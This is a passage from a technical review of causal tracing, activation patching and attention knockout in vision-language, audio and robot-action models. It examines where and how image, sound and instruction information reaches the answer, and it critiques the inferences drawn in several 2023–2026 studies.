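The choice between noise and replacement also changed the map for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under word replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists, because noise puts the model in states that never occurred in training. They explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

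Pairs that differ in only one respect are harder to make with images than with text, because two photographs that differ in one labelled object usually differ in background and lighting too. Salazar and colleagues avoided this for questions about left and right by mirroring the image, which reverses the answer but preserves the objects and the difficulty of the question. They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both images. Mirroring doesn't work for questions about colour, because it leaves the colours unchanged.

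### From BLIP to edited photographs

Palit, Pandey and colleagues released the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They applied it to BLIP, which has an image encoder, a question encoder that reads the image through cross-attention, and a decoder that writes the answer. They added noise to all 577 patch embeddings of each image, then restored one hidden state at a time in the question encoder or the decoder. They tested 200 colour questions from the COCO-QA dataset, because BLIP answered 80% of questions of this type correctly. After trying noise factors from 0.1 to 30, they chose 5 so that restoration would be neither trivial nor impossible.

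Restoring hidden states made much difference only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the question separately from the image until the final layers, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that also contribute. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the layers after a patch still receive input from the corrupted image through cross-attention. A state restored in layer 4 could encode the right colour but lose its influence as later layers bring in noise.

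*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B with "semantic image pairs", replacing, for example, a picture of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass. The pairs came from three datasets covering objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions. Only the last MLP layers stood out when noise was used, but the early and middle layers also stood out with the pairs. Pairs made with an image generator gave similar maps. The late pattern in BLIP therefore depends at least partly on the noise, which weakens the idea that the model doesn't use the image until its last layers.

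It is less clear that the maps from pairs are correct. Golovanevsky and colleagues support them by noting that they resemble maps from text corruption and that other studies also find the middle layers important. Neither comparison tests the maps against a known correct answer. They also cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise can produce illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda made a weaker claim.

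Patching attention heads one at a time revealed a few that mattered across all three datasets, whether the researchers corrupted the image or the text. One cross-attention head in BLIP links a word to the matching part of the picture. The corresponding heads in LLaVA appear only to reduce attention to a few uninformative image patches that otherwise receive most of it. These descriptions come from the heads' attention maps. Patching showed that the heads affect the answer but didn't test what they do.

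Later work controlled the differences between paired images more closely. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) edited only the part of the picture relevant to the question. GPT-4o proposed a change, such as red to green, a segmentation tool outlined the region and an image editor altered it. The researchers inspected the results and discarded about 10% of the edits. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, restoring hidden states had its main effect in roughly layers 5–10 when the edit changed an object, and layers 9–15 when it changed an attribute or relation. *V-SEAM* included only cases where the model answered correctly on the original picture and failed on the edited one, so these layer ranges describe only questions where the edit changed the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) goes further by patching between pictures of blue and yellow bananas, each of which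 has its own definite answer.

### Which positions restore the answer

Researchers still often corrupt images with noise because this doesn't require paired images. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) used noise to produce one of the most detailed maps so far. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether an object was present in each of 500 COCO photographs that did contain it, and added noise to the whole image. They then restored attention outputs, MLP outputs or whole hidden states, one layer at a time, in seven groups of positions, including the image tokens showing the object, the word naming it, and the last position.

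Restoring attention outputs had a particularly strong effect at the last position in the middle layers. For MLP outputs, the researchers describe the effect as moving from the object's image tokens in early layers to the object's name in middle layers and the last position in deeper layers. This resembles the mediated account of the strawberry, in which the colour passes through the question's words. But restoring the state at the object's name shows only that this state can help the model answer. To test whether the model needs that route, the experimenter would also have to insert corrupted states there.

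Another limitation is that every question was about an object that was present, so the right answer was always "yes". A state that made the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything would therefore also count as recovering visual information. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues added the outputs of the most effective layers to later layers while the model answered normally. On a difficult part of POPE, a benchmark that also includes questions about absent objects, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. A general push towards "yes" would be unlikely to produce that gain, since it would cause errors on the absent objects. Restricting the method to the first ten layers gave 78.5%, and restricting it to the last ten gave 80.4%.

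Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) applied the same design to sound in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*. They traced how five models answer questions about which animal a recording contains or about the speaker's emotion, gender or language. For the corrupted run, they replaced the recording with silence of the same length. They excluded cases where the model was wrong with the original recording, was right with silence, or gave the right answer no more probability with the recording than with silence. In the patched run, they restored the original states at all text positions in one layer but did not restore those at the audio positions.

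Recovery across layers differed by model family. In two versions of DeSTA, it rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero in the early layers, then rose abruptly in the last third of the network, around layers 18 to 31. Voxtral's recovery peaked earlier than either family's for emotion and gender. When the researchers restored one text position at a time, restoring the last position produced the most recovery in every model. For some questions, restoring the words that name the possible answers had a smaller effect in the middle layers.

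Chen and colleagues call these patterns progressive, late and early fusion, and suggest that Qwen's early layers might run as a text-only processor to save computation. But the data don't show that these layers do nothing with the sound, because they may be preparing the states at the audio positions for later layers to read. When restoring the text positions at layer 10 recovers nothing, this shows only that those positions do not yet hold enough to produce the answer while the audio positions still hold states computed from silence. The text positions may hold no audio information, or they may hold some that later layers overwrite as they attend to the silent audio positions.

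Silence is not quite a neutral baseline either, although Chen and colleagues treat it as one. It contains no speaker, so a question about the speaker's gender has no answer. A recording of the same sentence by a speaker of another gender would isolate gender, much as the yellow strawberry isolates colour.

### When the clean answer is wrong

Restoring a clean state moves the model towards the answer it gave in the clean run, which may be wrong. This matters in Liu and colleagues' study of object hallucination, which compared questions that models answered correctly with questions on which they reported an absent object. The study used 1,000 questions from the adversarial part of POPE, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects shown. The five models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B. Noise at three times the standard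 deviation of the image tokens reduced accuracy to about chance.

Liu and colleagues restored the output of one attention step or MLP at a time and measured the indirect effect in logit differences. Between 26 and 48 components per model had clearly different effects on correct and hallucinated answers. They call the components with a larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway. Grounding components lay mostly in the middle and late layers. The detailed layer profiles hardly matched between models, even between the two sizes of InternVL3, so a layer range found in one model poorly predicts the range in another.

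In the grounding pathway, 61–83% of the individual effects favoured the right answer when the model had answered correctly, compared with 21–33% when it had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues explain that restoring a component pulls the model towards the answer it gave with the uncorrupted image, which in the latter cases is the hallucination. They infer that the grounding components have come to carry the model's priors in place of visual evidence.

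The sign change does not fully support that inference. Suppose the clean run hallucinates with a logit difference of −2 and the corrupted run is undecided at 0. A component that recovers 60% of the gap then has an indirect effect of −1.2, whether it carries an expectation or a faulty reading of the picture. The selection of components also contributes to the sign change, because those in the grounding pathway were chosen for having larger effects on correct answers than on hallucinated ones.

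The evidence for redundancy is more direct. On average, restoring a whole pathway at once had only 0.32 times the effect expected from adding up the sizes of its components' individual effects. Many components evidently carry overlapping information, as in the OR circuit. Consistent with this, halving the outputs of the grounding pathway left the accuracy of both InternVL3 models nearly unchanged. All five models still need the pathway as a whole, since setting its outputs to zero reduced their accuracy to chance. Scaling down the hallucination pathway, or its ten strongest components in LLaVA, reduced hallucinations by 40–76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The hallucination rate fell most in Llama-3.2-Vision, from 18.4% to 4.4%.

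### Tracing inside the image encoder

The studies so far start from the image encoder's output. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) instead patched hidden states inside the encoder and tested whether the tokens that restore the output lie on the target object. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and measured the fraction of the lost score that restoring each token recovered. Across 100 samples, this fraction had a correlation of only 0.062 with the token's overlap with the target object. In six larger vision-language models, with images corrupted by either blur or diffusion-style noise, the average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Restoring some single tokens had large effects, so the weak correlations do not simply reflect a lack of influential tokens.

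These numbers are hard to interpret because overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area shared by the token's patch and the object's box divided by the total area the two cover. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an overlap of 0.05. The paper's main example of a misplaced token recovers 0.718 of the score and has an overlap of 0.049, close to the value for such a patch. The measure also gives lower values to patches inside large objects than to patches inside small ones, so a correlation across many pictures mixes location with object size.

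Better evidence comes from influential tokens that have no overlap with the object, which Kumar S and colleagues also report. These tokens are not surprising, because attention within the encoder can move information about the strawberry to a patch of background. Restoring only the language model's hidden states at the image positions that show the strawberry may therefore leave out some of what the encoder recorded about it.

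### Carrying visual information and combining it with the question

In all these experiments, the question stays the same and only the picture or recording changes. A large recovery therefore shows that the restored state carries information the corruption removed, in a form later layers can use, but not that the state combines this information with the question. For example, if restoring the state at the last position in layer 20 brings back the answer "blue", that state might encode that the object asked about is blue, or it might encode only the colour.

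Restoring hidden states can recover the correct answer even at positions where the model hasn't combined the image with the question. Restoring all the image positions before the first layer undoes the corruption completely, so recovery is 100%, but the states at those positions contain nothing about the question yet. If the image comes before the question and the model has a causal mask, they contain nothing about it at any later layer either. With a blue strawberry and a yellow lemon in the image, the restored states would support the right answer to a question about either fruit, and later layers would still have to select the colour that the question asks for. To locate that selection, an experiment has to vary the question as well as the image.

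## Exchanging hidden states between matched inputs

Researchers can also exchange hidden states between two runs whose inputs differ in one chosen respect, such as the colour in the picture or the wording of the question. Neither input contains noise, and each run has its own definite answer. The exchange can transfer only what differs between the runs, so the choice of inputs determines which part of the computation the experiment can detect.

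### What each contrast isolates

Suppose the recipient run has a picture of a blue strawberry and the question "What colour is this strawberry?" An image contrast keeps the question but gives the donor run a picture of a yellow strawberry. A patch can then transfer the colour, or an answer computed from it, but nothing about what the question asks for. An instruction contrast keeps the picture and changes the question, so a patch can transfer only what the model computed from the new wording.

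| Contrast | Recipient run | Donor run | What a patch can transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Blue strawberry, "this strawberry" | Yellow strawberry, "this strawberry" | The visible colour, or the answer |
| Instruction (source) | Blue strawberry, "this strawberry" | Blue strawberry, "most strawberries" | Whether to report the visible or the usual colour, or the answer |
| Instruction (object) | Blue strawberry and yellow lemon, "the strawberry" | Same picture, "the lemon" | Which fruit the question is about, or the answer |

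The answer appears in every row because a state from a late layer may already contain it. A patch at a late layer that changes the answer from "blue" to "yellow" may have carried over little more than the word "yellow".

Golovanevsky and colleagues recoloured pictures of objects, producing pairs that can be used to contrast two images or to contrast an object's visible colour with its usual one. They used pictures on white backgrounds, chose each new colour from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT rated least likely, and changed the hue only within the object's outline. The paired pictures therefore have the same background and lighting. Each picture shows a single object, so the dataset cannot test how a model uses the question to select between two objects, such as a strawberry and a lemon.

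### Exchanges whose result is known in advance

Some exchanges give the donor's answer whatever mechanism the model uses. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the states that the previous layer produced. The states at all $n$ positions after layer $\ell$ therefore determine the model's prediction $y$ for the next token:

$$y=F_\ell(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_n^{\ell})$$

If the experimenter replaces all of these states with the donor's, the remaining layers repeat the donor's computation and return its answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set a complete cut and prove that patching it transfers exactly the total effect of changing the input.

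The two small models with identical curves show why a complete exchange cannot test a hypothesis about where a model reads the colour. Model A reads it from the text position and model B from the image position. If the recipient has a blue strawberry ($v=1$) and the donor a yellow one ($v=-1$), exchanging both states changes the output to −1 in both models. Exchanging only the text state distinguishes the models, because the output changes to −1 in model A but stays at 1 in model B.

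The proof requires that the two inputs have equal length and aligned positions, and that no image information enters after the patched layer. Qwen3-VL violates the last condition for patches in its first layers, where it adds more visual features, and Llama-3.2-Vision violates it for patches before its last cross-attention layer. The guarantee also covers only the next token. When a model writes a longer answer, each new token can attend to keys and values that the recipient run computed below the patched layer.

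The last position after the last layer is also a complete cut, because only the final normalisation and the output layer follow it. Before the first layer, the last position usually holds the same token in both runs, so exchanging it there changes nothing. A curve of the effect of last-position patching across layers must therefore start at zero and end at the donor's answer in every model. The rise itself is not evidence for any hypothesis, but the layer where it begins can be, because the procedure fixes only the curve's endpoints.

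Exchanging the states at only some positions is informative because the rest of the layer still comes from the recipient. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small text model reads two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, exchanging the states at just one of these words has roughly half the effect of a complete exchange. Studies of vision-language models often exchange only the states at image positions. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) does this one layer at a time. If the answer changes, later layers were still using information at those positions.

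Complete exchanges are still useful for checking code, since a patch that fails to reproduce the donor's answer indicates a misaligned position or an implementation mistake. Replacing a state with itself is a similar check. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced the stored keys and values at image positions with ones recomputed from the same image, and the output stayed identical in all 59 runs.

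### An ordinary banana for a blue one

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) patched hidden states between runs that differed only in the image. The recipient run had a recoloured object, such as a blue banana, and the donor run had the ordinary yellow one, with the same question about the object's colour. The researchers tested 100 examples in each of nine models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They patched close to the layer where the logit lens begins to favour the visible colour over the usual one. In the examples they illustrate, this was layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL.

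| Positions replaced | Answers that changed from the altered to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image positions | 51–84% |
| Text positions | 0–2% |
| Last position | 0–1% |

Replacing the hidden state at the last position left 90–98% of outputs completely unchanged. The researchers conclude that last-position patching does not work for vision-language models, and that patching the full sequence shows that the chosen layer causes the decision.

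The full-sequence result doesn't support that conclusion, because exchanging the hidden states at every position replaces everything the later layers receive. If the patch worked as intended, the patched run repeated the donor run from that layer on, and the same figures would have appeared at almost any layer. Among the examples where the recipient had originally named the altered colour, 79–94% flipped. This is close to the 82–87% accuracy that Golovanevsky and colleagues measured on ordinary pictures in three models, as expected if the patched run produced the model's answer for the ordinary picture.

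The same argument undermines two further inferences. There is no reason to expect a donor run with a yellow banana to produce "blue". The fact that none of the 900 patched runs changed from the usual colour to the altered one therefore doesn't confirm that the layer acts in one direction only, as the researchers claim. A complete exchange also leaves no unpatched route that could compensate, which counts against their suggestion that the answers that didn't flip may reflect redundancy across layers.

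The choice of donor limits what the experiment can show about conflict between seeing and remembering. The donor's picture shows a yellow banana, and bananas are usually yellow, so an answer of "yellow" could come from the picture or from memory. A green banana would separate the two, since the patched answer would be "green" if the exchange transferred the visible colour. Lietzow and colleagues describe the paper as studying models that answer from memory even when asked about the picture, but the reported rates imply that 73–91% of recipient runs in the patching experiment initially named the visible colour.

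The partial exchanges are better evidence. Image-only patching produced 97–101% as many flips as the full exchange in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, and 100% in the two largest models. So in these models, the layers after the patch still took the colour from the image positions. This favours the direct account of the strawberry question over a version of the mediated account in which those layers take the colour only from the question's words.

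Image-only patching retained less of the effect in the smaller InternVL2 (81%) and in Qwen2-VL-7B (70%). In Qwen2-VL, the full exchange flipped 82 answers, image-only patching flipped 57 and text-only patching flipped none, so some answers changed only when both groups of positions were exchanged. The text positions may already have held a copy of "blue" that preserved the original answer when only the image states were replaced, and the image states may have done the same when only the text states were replaced. The text positions could therefore carry colour information despite their near-zero result. The test also can't show whether they carry the instruction, because the instruction was the same in both runs.

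### The same picture with another question

In work published in June 2026, Lietzow and colleagues compared two instructions on the same dataset. Both runs used the same recoloured object, but one question asked for the colour of "this strawberry here" and the other for the colour a strawberry "usually" has. The researchers patched only the last position, in both directions, exchanging whole hidden states, the outputs of single attention heads or MLP outputs. They measured the recovered fraction of the logit difference and the flip rate, the share of examples where the top answer changed.

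The analysis included only objects for which a model answered both questions correctly. This left 73 to 212 of 467 objects, depending on the model, because the models often named the visible colour even when asked for the usual one. The results therefore describe only the minority of cases in which a model could give the usual colour despite the picture.

Patching whole hidden states changed remembered answers into visible ones at earlier layers than it changed visible answers into remembered ones. The table gives the first layer at which at least half the answers flipped.

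| Model | Number of layers | Usual to visible colour | Visible to usual colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

Lietzow and colleagues take this ordering as evidence that models answer from the picture by default and need extra computation to answer from memory. But the gaps between layers measure that asymmetry poorly. Suppose the score for "red" minus the score for "blue" is +2 when the model answers from memory and −6 when it answers from the picture. A patch towards "blue" has to recover only a quarter of this 8-point range to flip the answer, while a patch towards "red" has to recover three quarters. The flips would occur at different layers even if patches in both directions recovered the same fraction at every layer.

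The two largest gaps may also be limited by the number of layers in the models. The paper numbers its attention heads from layer 0. If it numbers hidden states the same way, layer 31 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 25 in PaliGemma-3B are the last layers, where last-position patching must succeed, so those crossings could not have come any later. The recovered fraction, which doesn't depend on where an answer flips, also rose earlier and more strongly for states from the visible-colour run. The asymmetry is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than the table suggests.

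Only 2.5–4.8% of attention heads had a clear effect when patched individually, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Patched one at a time, the heads that promoted the donor's answer flipped 27–74% of answers towards the visible colour and at most 2.6% towards the usual colour. When the researchers set the outputs of all these heads to zero, 68–96% of remembered answers changed to the visible colour, while only 0.8–7.5% of visible-colour answers changed. MLPs had weaker and less consistent effects.

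Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on WHOOPS!, a set of pictures that defy common sense, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same heads. On these pictures, setting the promoting heads to zero changed 38–59% of remembered answers and 4–14% of visible ones. There were only 17 to 33 examples per model, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five.

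The researchers also ran an image contrast, keeping the question and exchanging states between the original and recoloured pictures. About 61% of the heads identified this way were also identified in the instruction contrast. But in three models, setting the promoting heads from the image contrast to zero reversed the direction of the effect seen with the instruction contrast. It changed 40.6% of visible-colour answers and 1.4% of remembered ones in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 32.1% and 3.8% in LLaVA-NeXT, and 9.0% and 0.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In both PaliGemma models, the direction stayed the same.

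Lietzow and colleagues conclude from both contrasts that visual answers are more robust, since even 40.6% is well below 68–96%. That comparison of sizes is fair, but the reversal also shows that an instruction contrast underestimates the role of heads that carry the colour, because both of its runs contain the same colour. The claim that vision is the default is therefore stronger for how the model chooses between sources than for how the colour reaches the answer.

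### Why the papers disagree about the last position

Last-position patching had almost no effect in April and a large effect in June. Depth explains part of the difference, because the April experiment patched one layer near the middle of the network, where the colour information may not yet have reached the last position. When Lietzow and colleagues used an image contrast, last-position patching did work, mainly in the second half of the network. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise reports little effect in Qwen2.5-VL-3B before about layer 21 of 36, then a sharp increase at layer 27.

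Depth cannot explain the difference in results for LLaVA-NeXT, which both papers tested. In the April paper, the model's crossover is around layer 13, and last-position patching near that depth flipped at most 1% of answers. In the June paper, patching at layer 12 already flipped half the answers towards the visible colour. The different contrasts could plausibly explain this. By layer 12, the last position may encode that the question is about this particular strawberry without yet encoding "blue". Under the instruction contrast, transferring that state would be enough to flip the answer, because later layers can still retrieve "blue" from the recipient's own picture. Under the image contrast, both runs contain the same request, so the patch would change almost nothing.

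The two results are therefore compatible. Patching the last position can reveal the instruction at a depth where it reveals little about the colour, and it fails for colour only before information about the colour reaches that position. The direction of the exchange may also contribute to the difference. The April experiment moved answers towards the usual colour, which was the harder direction in the June paper, although that paper used a different contrast.

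### An answer that neither run gave

In a stronger test, the predicted answer differs from both the recipient's and the donor's. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* applies such a test to Qwen2-VL-7B, which is shown a picture of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square in a given direction from another. The donor run uses squares of other colours and a question about another direction. In the paper's example, the recipient's answer is "red", the donor's answer is "black", and the recipient's picture has a blue square in the place the donor's question refers to. If the hidden state at the last position encodes the square's place, patching it from the donor run into the recipient run should produce "blue".

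Across 100 pairs, patching at layers 0–19 left the recipient's answer unchanged. At layers 20–22, the model gave the colour of the square at the donor's location in the recipient's picture, and at layers 23–27 it gave the donor's answer. The construction guarantees the donor's answer at the final layer, but not the intermediate stage, where the answer combines the donor's location with a colour from the recipient's picture. The last position therefore seems to encode which square matters before it encodes the colour. All five models tested showed the same pattern. This makes the explanation for LLaVA-NeXT more credible, in which the last position also holds what to look for before it holds the result.

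*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested whether a hidden state patched in from a donor input would supply an intermediate spatial fact that the recipient would then use in its own next step. The patches changed some answers, but the predicted exchange of facts did not appear.

### Editing one part of a photograph

V-SEAM contrasts everyday photographs with locally edited versions. Wang and colleagues drew 12,647 yes/no questions from the GQA dataset, covering materials, colours, animals, vehicles, indoor objects, spatial relations and actions.

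To check that the edits left the rest of the picture intact, they compared image-encoder features before and after each edit. On the colour questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 for their edits, compared with 0.69 when an image generator redrew the whole picture, 0.60 for masking, and 0.88 to 0.34 for Gaussian noise, depending on its strength. By this measure, the edited pictures stayed close to the originals overall, but properties other than the intended one may also have changed.

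Restoring the original states at the image positions had an effect mainly in early layers, while the question positions became more important after about layer 15. At the last position, attention outputs had their largest effect at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP. MLP outputs had their largest effect later, at layer 18 in LLaVA and layer 23 in InstructBLIP. Wang and colleagues infer that attention retrieves the relevant content and the MLPs contribute more to the final decision.

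The yes/no format makes the late effects hard to interpret. For the question "Is the shirt blue?", the donor and recipient states may differ in the shirt's colour, in the result of comparing that colour with "blue", or only in the answer word, "yes" or "no". The shift in effect from image to question positions is more informative, because each exchange replaced the states at only some positions, and nothing in the method required either group to become more influential at a particular depth.

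### Matching an edited word with an edited picture

Most pairs change either the picture or the question. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (October 2026) uses both kinds in one task, in which three models judged whether an image and a prompt were safe in combination. In 57 pairs, the picture stayed the same and one word of the prompt changed, for example from "behind the railing" to "beyond the railing" beside a steep drop. In another 60 pairs, the prompt stayed the same and part of the picture changed, such as a traffic signal. The intervention used only the pairs that a model judged correctly, which left 26 to 36 text pairs and 15 to 25 image pairs per model.

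Patching the changed word or region had the most effect in early layers, while patching the last position had the most effect in later ones. The researchers define this handoff as the first layer where patching the last position from the safe run into the unsafe run recovers more than half the difference between the two runs in the model's probability of judging the input safe.

| Model | Layers | Handoff with changed text | Handoff with changed image |
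|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | Layer 45 (0.43 to 0.69) | Layer 44 (0.09 to 0.51) |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | Layer 19 (0.35 to 0.62) | Layer 18 (0.07 to 0.53) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | Layer 26 (0.50 to 0.81) | Layer 26 (0.39 to 0.90) |

The figures in brackets give the recovery one layer earlier and at the handoff. Exchanging hidden states in the opposite direction moved the crossing by at most two layers.

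Part of this pattern follows from the experiment's design. Before the first layer, the text pairs differ at only one position, so exchanging that position transfers the whole effect. After the last layer, exchanging the last position must do the same. The design doesn't determine at what depth the effect shifts between these positions, or how sharply. In each model, the depths for the two kinds of edit were within one layer of each other. This suggests that evidence from words and pictures affects the verdict at the last position at about the same depth, although it doesn't show that the model combines them there.

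Patches at positions between the changed word and the last position had small effects on average. This is only weak evidence that information moves directly from the changed word to the last position, because the researchers patched the positions in between one at a time and then averaged the effects. If one position out of ten relayed the entire effect, the average would still be only 0.1. For the image pairs, they patched the critical word of the prompt separately. The average effect was again small, so that word probably wasn't the main relay, but other words could have relayed the effect together. Patching the edited region recovered less than the full effect even in early layers, partly because 46 of the 60 image pairs also differed outside that region.

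### Changing the instruction to a robot

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes the inputs and a separate network, the action expert, generates the movement. For 10,000 moments from recorded household tasks, the researchers kept the scene the same and changed the instruction in one of five ways, either substituting a synonym, a more general word, the opposite direction, or an object absent from the scene, or removing the instruction.

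Patching every layer separately for so many inputs is expensive, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching. This method uses the gradient of a score $M$ to predict what replacing an activation $a$ would do:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{altered}})^{\top}\nabla_a M$$

The score here was the error relative to the recorded movement. In both models, reversing a direction produced the largest estimated effects in the early layers, especially layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. In GR00T, naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym, and reversing a direction barely changed CKA despite its large effects.

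The estimates from attribution patching were reliable only for GR00T. On the layers that Wulff and Cangelosi also patched directly, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T and 0.089 for π0.5. With reversed directions, the estimated effect for π0.5 was positive, but the effect measured by activation patching was negative. The layer profile of π0.5 therefore can't support a claim about where the instruction acts until it is checked with direct patching.

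Even the real patches do not show whether the robot interprets the instruction correctly. The researchers compared every movement with the original recording, so a large error after "left" is changed to "right" shows that the word affected the movement, but not that the robot would reach to the right. Weak effects in single layers are also ambiguous because the altered instruction can enter again after the patch, through information the action expert receives from the vision-language model in later layers.

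## Blocking attention between image and text

Patching shows which hidden states affect an answer, but a state can affect it by more than one route. If replacing the image states at layer 10 turns "blue" into "yellow", the colour may have reached the answer by either the direct or the mediated route. Attention knockout tests each route by preventing chosen positions from attending to chosen other positions and measuring how much worse the answer gets. Geva and colleagues developed the method for text models in 2023. Researchers have since applied it to images, video and sound, and have used it to check curves from partial information decomposition.

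### How a knockout works

In each attention head, position $t$ gives position $j$ a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{tj}$. A knockout adds minus infinity to the scores of all positions in a blocked set $S$ before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later positions. The blocked weights become zero, and the softmax renormalises the others so that they still sum to one:

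$$a'_{tj}=0\ \text{ for } j\in S,\qquad a'_{tj}=\frac{a_{tj}}{1-\sum_{k\in S}a_{tk}}\ \text{ for } j\notin S$$

Suppose the last position gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 20% to other tokens. Blocking attention to the image raises the other two shares to 60% and 40%, so the knockout doubles the weight of the remaining tokens as well as removing the image.

Both effects appear in the two small models with identical curves. Blocking the image position reduces the output of model B, which reads the colour there, from $v$ to 0. In model A, which reads the text position, the same knockout raises the output from $v$ to $2v$, because the text position now receives all the attention instead of half. The knockout distinguishes the two models, but the change in model A comes entirely from renormalising the attention weights.

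A knockout leaves a position's hidden state unchanged and blocks only some later layers and positions from using it, whereas a patch changes the state for all of them. A knockout also needs no donor run, so it is easy to use on ordinary photographs. However, it can't show which information the blocked attention carried, because blocking attention to the strawberry removes its colour, shape and location together.

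Experimenters also choose which layers to block a route in. They can block it in a few neighbouring layers and leave it open in the rest, which tests whether the model needs the route in the blocked layers. To test whether the model can answer without the route, they block it in every layer.

### Two stages in the LLaVA models

The evidence for the mediated account of the strawberry comes largely from *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, in which Zhang and colleagues applied knockout to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question from the GQA dataset, with about 920 questions per type. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. Three types offer two options, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. The others ask where an object is, what two objects have in common, or whether the picture contains either of two things.

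For each layer, they blocked one route in a window of nine layers around it. They then compared the probability of the model's original answer before ($p_1$) and after ($p_2$) the knockout:

$$p_c=\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}\times 100$$

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Blocked route | Centre of the window | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From image to question | Layers 0–4 | About −60%, averaged over the six types |
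| From image to question | Near layer 10 | About −21% on four types, less on the other two |
| From question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% on questions about attributes |
| From image to last position | Any layer | Little, with a slight effect on questions about where an object is |

A 60% drop would lower a probability from 0.90 to 0.36, which can still be higher than any other word's. These figures therefore don't give the share of answers that changed.

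Zhang and colleagues interpret the two drops as two stages: general information about the picture enters the question's words first, and details of the relevant objects enter second. To test this, they divided the image patches into those that overlap an object named in the question and those that don't. Blocking attention from the question to the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking attention to the object patches caused most of the later one. For the strawberry, this would mean that information about the scene enters the question's words in the first layers and the fruit's colour enters near layer 10.

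The evidence is stronger for the order of the stages than for what happens in each one. The two groups of patches usually differ in size, so the early drop may partly reflect how many connections the researchers cut. Blocking equal numbers of object patches and randomly chosen background patches would control for this. Background patches may also hold more than general information, because the image encoder can move details of an object into them. Zhang and colleagues did rule out a related explanation involving a few patches with unusually long vectors, which are thought to store information about the whole image. Leaving these out (3.3 of 576 patches on average) did not change the pattern.

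The stages are also less distinct in the other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first drop was much smaller. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B showed a single drop, and the two stages appeared only when the researchers separated the object patches from the rest.

Wide windows locate effects imprecisely. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, so the early drop can't be attributed to the first five layers alone. The control is to repeat the experiment with other widths. Zhang and colleagues tried seven widths, from 1 to 15 layers, on one question type. The routes and their order stayed the same, but the two drops caused by blocking the image-to-question route gradually merged as the window widened. Narrow windows locate an effect more precisely but make it smaller, because the model can get the same information in a neighbouring layer.

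### Answer options as a meeting point

A question that lists possible answers gives the model specific words to compare with the picture. When the options came at the end of the question, Zhang and colleagues found that the last position received information mainly from them. In the second stage, much more visual information reached the correct option than the wrong one. When the options came in the middle, the correct one mattered less. The researchers suggest that the representations of words in the middle of a question lack its full context, because the causal mask hides the words that follow.

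Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found a similar pattern with video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 16 frames, an instruction to choose the correct description, and two Italian sentences that differed in one detail. For example, one pair attributed a girl's distress to either a cockroach or a loud noise. The 4,800 pairs covered spatial, causal and temporal details. The researchers blocked attention between the video and one part of the text at a time, in every layer, and counted how often the model's preferred sentence changed.

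| Text blocked from the video | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
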